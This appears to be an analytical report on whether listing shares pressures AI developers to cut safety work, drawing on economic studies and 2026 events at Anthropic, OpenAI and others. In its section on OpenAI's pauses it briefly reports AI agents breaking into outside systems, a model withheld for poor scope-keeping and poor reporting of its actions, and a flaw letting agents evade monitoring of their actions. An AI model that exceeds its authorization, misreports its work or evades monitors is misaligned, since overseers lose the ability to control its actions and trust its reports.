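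Relative to the matched workplaces, yearly injuries per employee fell by 0.74 to 1.00 percentage points, or 11% to 15% of the earlier rate. At an average workplace of 448 employees, that meant three or four fewer injuries a year. The fall began in the second year, which would make sense if new routines take time to work.

OSHA inspectors who arrived unannounced also became less likely to find violations under the new owners, which suggests that the drop in reported injuries was not just underreporting. The chance that an inspection uncovered a serious violation fell by 22% or 29%, depending on how many comparison workplaces the economists used.

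Some results suggest that relief from short-term pressure helped reduce injuries. Injuries fell more at firms that many analysts had followed or frequent traders had owned. A former executive of a buyout firm told the economists that owners sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years while they invested, and added, "you don't have that luxury in a public environment." Buyouts of already private firms produced no clear change in injuries, although the sample had only 108 such workplaces.

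Cohn and colleagues linked the fall in injuries to relief from market pressure in their 2018 draft, but called any such conclusion speculative in the later version. For example, analysts tend to follow large firms, so the result for analyst coverage may reflect firm size. Executives also said the new owners collected more information, watched operations more closely and concentrated on the core business, all of which a listed firm could do without changing its owners.

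Cost-cutting can remove a protection years before anyone notices. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Investigators found that the failure of a pressure valve contributed to the accident. They also found that managers under intense pressure to cut costs had dropped the valve's replacement from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. BP is a listed company, but one accident cannot show whether a private owner would have replaced the valve.

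Some coal mines have passed from private to listed owners, which allows a test in the other direction. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2022) found that safety got worse under listed ownership, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The change was concentrated where shareholders were likely to know much less than managers, which fits Stein's model, and where the previous owner had strong ties to the local community. An owner who knows the miners' families may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, so some of the harm may come from losing that owner rather than from pressure for quarterly earnings.

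### Banks that go public

Most theories of short-termism predict that a firm under pressure will spend too little. A bank can also raise this year's profit by taking more risk. Suppose it earns an extra 2 a year by lending to weaker borrowers, but has a 10% chance each year of losing 30. On average the lending loses the bank 1 a year, but it raises profit in nine years out of ten.

Falato and Scharfstein (2025), in *The Stock Market and Bank Risk‐Taking*, applied a design like Bernstein's to American banks, comparing those that went public with those that withdrew their filings. They measured risk with confidential ratings by government examiners. Banks took more risk after listing, and their performance improved in the short term but suffered in the long term. Risk rose more at banks whose investors cared more about short-term results, and at those whose chief executives had more short-term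 pay.

The main sample covered 528 banks belonging to 276 parent companies between 1990 and 2012, according to *Bank Risk Taking*, a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect. Examiners' ratings worsened even after the economists adjusted for changes investors could see in the accounts. Some of the extra risk was therefore hidden in things like less careful checks on borrowers, the kind of cut Stein's model predicts.

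CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Listed Banks Riskier Than Private Banks?* (2023) raises the possibility that aggressive managers are more likely to list their banks, because listed shares make it easier to buy other banks. Comparing banks that listed with banks that withdrew their filings removes much of this selection problem. Risk also rose at banks that did not diversify through acquisitions and at banks that raised little new capital, so a greater capacity to bear risk does not explain the whole increase.

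Kwan (2004), in *Testing the Strong-Form of Market Discipline*, also found that banks tended to take more risk when their shares were publicly traded, although Kwan had expected that a visible share price might restrain a bank by warning regulators and business partners of trouble. Falato, Favara and Scharfstein (2026), in *Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy*, found that listed banks loosened their mortgage standards much more than private ones during the American housing boom, and that the extra risk affected employment and consumer spending in the counties where they lent.

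The bank studies are the best evidence here that a listing can cause short-termism in the strict sense, because the banks' own later results suffered. But banks are unusual because government insurance protects most of their depositors, who therefore have little reason to move their money when a bank becomes riskier. A firm whose customers leave as soon as they see signs of trouble might behave more cautiously after listing.

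### Pollution and the identity of private owners

In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, Shive and Forster (2020) separated private firms owned by investment funds from independent ones, which most comparisons of listed and private firms don't do. Using Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data for 2007 to 2016, they found that independent private firms polluted less than listed firms and were less likely to incur penalties, while fund-owned firms did not differ from listed ones.

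In the 2019 draft, Shive and Forster adjusted for industry, location, size, revenue, debt and how much physical equipment a firm had. With these adjustments, independent private firms emitted 33% less greenhouse gas than listed firms in data on a broad range of industries, and 72% less in separate data on the largest emitters. The result depends heavily on the adjustments, because in the raw figures listed firms emitted less per dollar of revenue. Among electricity producers, accounting for the age of the generators cut the gap by about half.

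Short-termism does not obviously explain the gap, because a utility usually loses money by cutting greenhouse gases, and even a patient owner who cares only about profit would not do it. Among listed firms, those whose share prices reacted strongly to profit news did emit more, but the relationship disappeared when Shive and Forster accounted for other firm characteristics. They call the evidence for short-term pressure mixed.

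Owners' values might matter more. Shive and Forster cite a theory by Hart and Zingales in which shareholders with tiny stakes feel little responsibility for what a company does, so listed firms drift away from socially minded decisions. *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, a theoretical paper, reaches the opposite conclusion. For example, if a factory in a town of 1,000 people could spend 100 to prevent 200 of harm, each resident would gain 0.2. A resident who owned half the factory would pay 50 for that gain, but one who owned a thousandth would pay only 0.1 and so would vote for the clean-up.

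Small shareholders rarely decide how a plant operates, but large investors and boards may have some influence. In Shive and Forster's data, a rise of 10 percentage points in mutual fund ownership was associated with about 10% lower emissions, and each additional board member with about 7% lower emissions. But the funds may just prefer to invest in cleaner firms.

The most common type of private energy firm in the study was the customer-owned cooperative, which has little in common with an investor-backed developer such as OpenAI. The fund-owned firms are a better comparison, and they polluted about as much as listed ones. But they made up only 2.3% of the firms with emissions data, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

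### When scrutiny makes firms safer

Analysts' forecasts put pressure on managers, but analysts also question those managers. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that firms covered by more analysts had lower injury rates. Those firms also invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. In the published version, analysts based near a workplace had a stronger effect than distant ones, and the relationship was stronger where few workers belonged to unions or the firm's internal governance was weak. This suggests that analysts partly stand in for others who would complain about dangerous conditions.

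This finding is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result, because an extra analyst may improve safety in an ordinary year while a narrow gap between profit and the forecast makes it worse in a difficult one. The finding is harder to reconcile with the buyout study, in which injuries fell most at firms that many analysts had followed. If analysts protect workers, those firms should have lost the most protection when they went private. The new owners' closer monitoring may have more than replaced that protection, or firm size may explain one of the two results.

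This kind of scrutiny depends on outcomes that can be counted. An analyst can compare a firm's injury rate with a competitor's and ask why it has gone up, but can do much less about a risk that has not yet caused an accident.

### When accidents stop production

Safety can also pay for itself. From the late 1990s, price-regulated American utilities sold about half the country's commercial nuclear reactors to companies selling electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at the others and found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more power.

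The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut. Hausman (2014) explains in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* that managers in a competitive market therefore gain by avoiding incidents.

Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller improvement after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods used to study unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that the sales did not make reactors less safe is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made reactors safer.

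The sales test the effect of competition, not of a stock market listing. They are also better evidence on emergency shutdowns, which cost the owner money at once, than on rare disasters. Preventing a disaster that might happen once in several thousand years of operation earns almost nothing in a normal year, so a good record on shutdowns does not guarantee that managers are spending enough on preventing one.

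### Deaths in nursing homes

Private owners can also do serious harm. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that ownership by a private equity fund raised the death rate of nursing home patients by 11%. If 15 of every 100 patients would otherwise have died, that would mean one or two more deaths per 100. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10%, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

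The funds' homes took in healthier patients on average, so a simple comparison would have understated the damage. The economists corrected for this and, in the draft, compared the same homes before and after a fund bought them. Because most American nursing homes are run for profit, the economists could also separate the effect of fund ownership from that of the profit motive in general, as Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both declined under the funds.

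These funds are the same kind of owner that reduced injuries at listed firms. Cohn and colleagues also cite a study by Bernstein and Sheen in which restaurants' health ratings improved after buyouts. Industries differ in whether harm costs the owner money. A restaurant with a bad rating may lose customers, and an employer loses working time when someone gets hurt. A nursing home can cut staff and keep most of its income, because the government pays much of the bill and families find it hard to judge the quality of care. An owner who pursues profit more aggressively may therefore improve safety in one industry and worsen it in another.

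### How far AI resembles these industries

The average workplace in the buyout study had about 30 injuries a year, so a manager who cut training might see the number rise within months. Severe AI failures should be much rarer. In the earlier example, a developer with no testing programme had a 4% chance of a serious accident each year, or one every 25 years on average. The managers who cut the programme would probably have left before one happened. That delay makes cutting AI testing more tempting than cutting factory safety, so the injury studies may understate the effect of short-term pressure on AI developers.

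The severity of a possible failure has the opposite effect. A sprained back does not threaten an employer's survival, but a severe AI failure might destroy the developer, so a chief executive with most of her wealth in its shares has a strong reason to prevent one. That incentive is limited, because a company worth 1,000 that causes 5,000 of harm can lose only 1,000.

American employers covered by the workplace safety law must log every injury that needs more than first aid, and inspectors can ask to see the log. AI developers have no equally settled way to count failures or near misses. Without one, investors cannot easily compare companies, and boards cannot tie pay to a reliable measure of safety. This weakens the kind of scrutiny that seems to help in Bradley and colleagues' study, and makes it easier for managers to hide cuts to safety work. It also means a developer might report more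 failures simply because it looks harder for them.

Regulation has probably narrowed the differences between listed and private employers. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studied American states that stopped employers from firing workers for claiming compensation or reporting wrongdoing. Injuries fell substantially, and the protections explained 14% of the decline in the fatal injury rate between 1979 and 1994. Pressure on managers can do more harm where the law gives outsiders and staff less protection, so listing could have a larger effect at AI developers. But the bank results are a reason for caution about relying on supervision, since newly listed banks took more risk even though examiners were rating them.

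However, the injury studies may overstate how much being listed matters for AI failures whose harm falls almost entirely on people outside the firm, because even a patient owner would not have paid to prevent those failures.

The reactor result is reassuring mainly about AI failures that customers would complain about. A model that gives wrong answers or stops working loses customers quickly, as a reactor loses sales when it shuts down, so managers have good reason to keep paying for reliability work. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to justify on these grounds, because paying customers may hardly notice if a criminal uses the model to attack someone else's computers.

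Private ownership also differs between these industries and AI. The coal mines that became more dangerous had often lost an owner with local ties, and the cleaner energy firms were often cooperatives. An AI developer that already depends on outside investors has less of that kind of ownership to lose by listing, which suggests a smaller change than in either study. But a private developer whose founders or main owners now pay for safety work that does not raise profit could resemble the locally owned mines, especially if new shareholders gain enough votes to replace the people who approve the spending.

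## How a listing could press on safety work at an AI developer

An AI developer that wants to impress investors could save money or time on safety by employing fewer safety researchers, giving them less computing power, shortening the testing before a release, or releasing a model that it would otherwise have withheld.

| What the developer could reduce | Can investors see the cut? | How keeping it costs the company | Who mainly benefits from it |
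|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research staff | Rarely, unless researchers complain in public | Salaries, paid at once | Customers, outsiders and the company |
| Computing power for safety research | Almost never | Rent or depreciation, plus sales the chips could have earned | Customers, outsiders and the company |
| Testing time before release | They see the launch date but not the original plan | Revenue that arrives later | Customers if tests find faults, outsiders if they find dangerous abilities |
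| Willingness to withhold a model | Only if the company announces the model | Revenue that never arrives or goes to a competitor | Mostly outsiders |

Companies report research spending as a single total, so their accounts would not show a cut in safety staff, but researchers could speak publicly about it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", which started an industry-wide debate about the speed of AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Dismissing a whole safety team would probably attract at least as much attention.

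Computing power is easier to cut quietly than staff, because a safety team can keep all its members and lose half its chips without anyone outside noticing. The temptation is greatest when chips are scarce, because the company cannot sell the computing time that safety researchers use or train its next model with it. In the third quarter Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

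A company that stops an eight-week test plan after four weeks has the same payroll but starts earning revenue a month sooner. Withholding a model can cost far more than a month's delay. Anthropic's decision not to release its first chatbot in the summer of 2022 likely cost it billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

In Bebchuk and Stole's model, managers spend too much on what investors can see and too little on the rest. A listed developer might therefore advertise a large safety team but give it few chips and little time.

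### A worked example from Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% from $11.56 billion in the second. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its net loss was $23.29 billion, mostly because of accounting adjustments to its financing agreements.

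Assume that Anthropic spends $250 million a quarter on safety research and testing. This might cover $75 million for 300 people, at $1 million a year each, and $175 million for computing power. These figures are invented, and only the company-wide totals are real.

The assumed budget is 1.5% of revenue but equals 44% of the operating loss. A manager could cut the reported loss to $442 million by halving the budget. Dismissing a fifth of the staff would save only $15 million, less than 0.1% of revenue, and might cause a public row.

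The safety team's computing power is worth more to the company than it costs. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter and earned roughly $1.70 in revenue for each dollar spent. If it could sell the safety team's $175 million of capacity at that rate, it would bring in about $300 million in revenue.

Now suppose that testing delays a new model by a month, and that this costs the company a third of the quarter's growth. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion, so the company loses $1.8 billion in revenue, about seven times the assumed quarterly safety budget and three times the operating loss. One such delay a year would cost more than the company's assumed annual safety budget of $1 billion.

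A third is probably too high for most delays, because it assumes all growth depends on the new model. Some growth comes from models already on sale, and some customers will buy a month later. But a customer who signs with a competitor may stay there for years, so the loss could also be larger.

| Share of the quarter's growth lost | Revenue lost | Multiple of a $250 million safety budget |
|---|---|---|
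| 5% | $0.27 billion | 1.1 |
| 10% | $0.54 billion | 2.2 |
| A third | $1.8 billion | 7.2 |
| Half | $2.7 billion | 10.8 |

The delay costs less than the safety budget only if the company loses less than about 5% of its growth. If the true budget is $1 billion a quarter, that threshold rises to about 19%. The lost profit would also be smaller than the lost revenue. If serving the extra customers would have used up 60% of the $1.8 billion in lost revenue, the delay costs $720 million in profit, which is still nearly three times the smaller budget.

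There is also less reason to cut the budget if investors watch a different measure of profit. Asianet Newsable reports an adjusted operating margin of about 15% for the quarter, which implies a profit of about $2.5 billion. The $250 million budget is a tenth of that profit, rather than 44% of a loss. Under most of these assumptions, pressure is more likely to affect testing time and the willingness to withhold a model than the payroll.

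The share price could make a delay look even more costly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the company's third-quarter growth disappointing, based on an early estimate of 45% (Mowshowitz, 2026). He reported that the company's valuation on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by about 4% on the news. A 4% fall from Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at listing would be $60 billion.

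A patient owner would weigh the $1.8 billion the company actually loses, while a manager who cares about today's share price might weigh something closer to $60 billion, because investors may take slower growth as a sign that the products are getting worse. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic had also been losing ground to OpenAI that quarter.

Investors might react more calmly if the company explained that it was delaying a model for safety. But a company with a disappointing model could give the same explanation, so investors would have reason to doubt it. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could confirm that the tests had found a real problem. Anthropic has committed to hosting such evaluators, and they might protect testing time by reducing how far the share price falls after an honest delay.

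### Reasons the pressure may be weak

Anthropic has enough cash to wait. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, before it raised any money from its IPO. The $1.8 billion assumed for the delay is 1.4% of that. As Stein argued, managers with ample reserves can ignore investors for a while.

However, much of the money is already committed. Anthropic has agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It has to pay for that computing whether or not it has a new model to sell, so delaying a model saves little money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions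 of dollars. Mowshowitz is more optimistic, pointing out that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

Customers may also pay for safety. Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over the past year. Their demands probably protect reliability research better than they protect tests for dangerous abilities.

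Some customers would prefer less caution. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will reconsider their guardrails as they compete with Chinese models that are likely to answer any question.

If a serious accident cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, shareholders would lose $300 billion. A delay that costs $1.8 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an accident by 0.6 percentage points. A high valuation therefore gives patient owners a strong reason to test carefully. But a manager who expects the delay itself to reduce the company's market value by $60 billion would want it to lower the chance by 20 percentage points.

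Listing also forces a company to describe its risks to investors. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, has nearly 100 pages on them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so managers have to be careful about what they say about their safety work.

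The company can protect itself from lawsuits with a general warning, without telling investors how long it tested a particular model. Mowshowitz thinks the company uses the prospectus to play down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds like a normal business. This is one reader's judgement of the tone, but it is a little worrying, because a company planning expensive delays would have good reason to warn investors in advance.

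### Who can overrule investors at Anthropic

Anthropic has taken most of the power to act on impatience away from its shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, sets out five classes of shares:

- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote a share.
- Class N, which mostly belongs to business partners, has no votes except where the law requires them.
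- Class F is a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters.
- Class T lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- Class E gives employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters.

Anthropic's trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders hold a majority of the votes for the other three. An activist fund that bought every Class A share still could not replace a director or force the company to release a model. Founders with ordinary control shares lose voting power as they sell their stakes, but the 50.1% held by Anthropic's founders does not depend on how much of the company they own.

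The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need several years to replace the board.

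These rules also stop shareholders who want more caution from imposing it. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, complained that the structure "gives no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism", as quoted in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. If the founders decided to shorten testing, a pension fund that objected could do little except sell its shares.

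The trustees might object, since their job is to keep the company balancing profit against its mission. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule them, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an original design that already let a large enough majority of shareholders overrule the trustees. The required majority was to grow over time, because commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

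### The OpenAI Foundation and public benefit status

OpenAI relies on a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Under a restructuring completed in October 2025, the Foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors and can replace them. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. On paper, this protects the kind of decision that the worked example suggests is most exposed. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so outsiders do not know whether it would keep these arrangements after an IPO.

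Law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter doubt that such arrangements are stable. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profit, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to give up. The more profit the guardians sacrifice, the more investors will want to remove them. Fried and Reiter say this risk can explain why Anthropic adopted a "kill switch" that allowed a large majority of investors to remove its guardians. They wrote the paper before Anthropic published its prospectus.

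OpenAI's history shows that a board's legal power over a company can have little effect. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker, 2026). The board had the authority to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff and money. OpenAI was private at the time, so a company can face this kind of pressure without being listed.

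Both companies are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. This legal form matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer without breaching their duty to shareholders, even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price.

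Public benefit corporation status permits directors to give up profit for safety, but does not say how much. A company can decide for itself what benefits humanity, and Delaware requires it to report on its progress to shareholders only every other year, according to HeadTopics. Shareholders can sue if they think the balance is wrong, but members of the public whom a model might harm cannot. The status therefore gives a useful defence to directors who already want to delay a model, but puts little pressure on those who don't.

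Kreps expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly. In a Lawfare podcast, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier and Roberto Tallarita, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, discussed what would make a commitment to safety precautions last when it conflicts sharply with profit. A commitment is more likely to last if breaking it would hurt the people in charge, and neither company's legal form guarantees that it would.

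### Pressure that votes cannot block

The founders' votes cannot make anyone buy Anthropic's next issue of shares. If the company needs more money in two years, investors who dislike its delays can offer a lower price. Its large cash reserve postpones this problem, but the company is likely to face it eventually because its spending commitments run until 2045.

Competition puts pressure on both listed and private developers. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A listing adds to this pressure mainly by giving competitors more money and showing everyone each day what investors think of a competitor's latest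 release.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident of safety. He sounded less firm in a CNBC interview the same day, when he compared the company's approach to having a car that can do 200 miles an hour and driving it at 90. According to the Los Angeles Times, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research has found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago.

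These statements do not necessarily conflict. A company could refuse to slow its research alone and still hold back each finished model until it was satisfied. But Amodei did not say how much confidence is enough, and Anthropic's managers will judge that themselves, knowing what the delay costs. If a competitor releases a better model, they could shorten the tests and still sincerely believe they had kept the promise.

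The voting structure gives little protection against pressure from the company's own staff. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic worried before its IPO that money might come to matter more than its mission. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a workforce that includes true believers in the mission, people hoping to profit from the IPO, and effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and often worries about AI. The first two groups may disagree about a delay that lowers the share price.

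Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest, and the founders must wait up to a year. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $5 million and sells a tenth of them immediately. If a delayed launch lowers the price by 4% just before she can sell the remainder, she loses $180,000. She has no vote on the launch, but she may be running the tests or deciding whether to report a doubtful result.

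Some employees joined to make AI safe and might resign if managers cut safety tests. Staff can therefore press a company towards caution as well as speed. Anthropic's employees also have some formal power through their Class E votes, and the trustees could lose if employees sided with the founders against them.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens but does not remove their personal interest in the share price, since a higher price also gives them more to donate. More of the staff's money will be at risk in the months before May 2027 than in an ordinary quarter, so a model due for release that spring would be an early test of whether the company protects its testing time.

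## The record of listed and private AI developers

OpenAI, which has always been private, has spent heavily on safety work but has also reportedly fallen short on it. Press reports in 2024 said that it had not kept a pledge to give safety research a fifth of its computing power, and reports in 2025 said that it had shortened its testing before releases. A listed developer under pressure might make the same cuts, because outsiders can rarely see them, but OpenAI seems to have made them without a daily share price to protect.

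### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, however, OpenAI made several costly decisions in favour of safety, after its AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and early tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, could carry out serious cyberattacks largely on its own. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

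OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. It gives no total cost, but it estimates that the automated systems now monitoring the company's most capable models during training and testing use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor.

That figure does not mean OpenAI has met its earlier pledge, because it is a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI monitors, which is only part of what the company uses. Monitoring a model during training is also different from researching how to make future models safer.

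OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September. The pause lasted 11 days (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*) and ended on 1 October, after the company had cut off the models' internet access. In late September, OpenAI also said it had held back an update called GPT-6.1 Astra. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

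Withholding GPT-6.1 may have contributed to OpenAI's revenue shortfall in November, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Business customers would object to both faults, so releasing the model might also have cost OpenAI revenue.

Being private probably made these decisions easier, because OpenAI had no public share price that could fall when it announced them. But OpenAI was trying to raise money in September, and delays to its best models were unlikely to impress investors.

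Fortune reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, already required it to pause development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk. So OpenAI was partly keeping a written promise, and it might have acted differently without one.

Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI delayed a model more easily than they can judge whether it used the time well. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

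### Anthropic before and after its listing

Anthropic weakened one of its main safety promises while it was private. It had promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, nine months before it listed, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

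Competition is a better explanation for Anthropic's change than its IPO, although the company may already have been preparing for the IPO, as the press reported in 2025. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, which is private, and Google DeepMind and Meta, which are part of listed companies, had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. A developer that pauses alone risks losing customers to its competitors, whether it is listed or private.

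Anthropic also gave up revenue while it was private. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, but kept the original Mythos restricted to selected partners. It had earlier lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. At the end of August it announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

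Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that Anthropic's trustees and founders had agreed on delaying Mythos, but "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack." If Anthropic can accept such delays only while it is ahead, losing its lead could matter more than listing its shares.

Anthropic does not appear to have changed its safety policy since it listed on 19 November, but a few weeks is too short to be reassuring. It may not yet have had to choose between a profitable release and further tests. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law scholar, gave NPR the example of a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra testing. Anthropic was in a similar position with Mythos while it was private, so a comparable decision now would help show whether listing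 has changed its behaviour.

Some changes at Anthropic that might look like effects of the listing began before it. The day after the shares began trading, the Los Angeles Times reported METR's finding that the company's development has sped up, but the finding describes a period when Anthropic was private. Nolan writes that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. She also reports that some prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the run-up to the IPO. Rapid growth can change any company's culture, but these changes could also be early effects of the coming sale.

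### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google has been listed since 2004 and Meta since 2012, long before either built a chatbot, so neither has a record of building chatbots as a private company for comparison. In 2025 Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after making the model available. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the day it released the model. But two reports from different years are not enough to show a difference between listed and private developers.

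The Future of Life Institute also asked companies whether the version of their latest flagship model they released was the one they had tested. Google DeepMind answered that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary published with the model. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they had released the version they tested. The institute also printed the answer about Gemini under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's practice is unclear.

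OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely before outside testers finished their safety tests. A dangerous model could do harm in that period, particularly if it had access to the company's code and computers.

Listed companies can hold back models too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay probably cost Meta less than a similar one would cost Anthropic or OpenAI, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

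SpaceX became a listed company on 12 June 2026, nine days after the institute stopped collecting evidence on its AI business, xAI. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They described "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous abilities, including no data on whether its models could do AI research. They also found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. This poor record dates from when SpaceX was private, so the listing cannot be the direct cause.

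### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index twice a year that grades AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

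| Developer | Ownership on 3 June 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private; listed in November | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of listed Alphabet | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Listed | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong since January | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of listed Alibaba | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, private until 12 June | 0.65 | F |
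| DeepSeek | Private | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Private | 0.33 | F |

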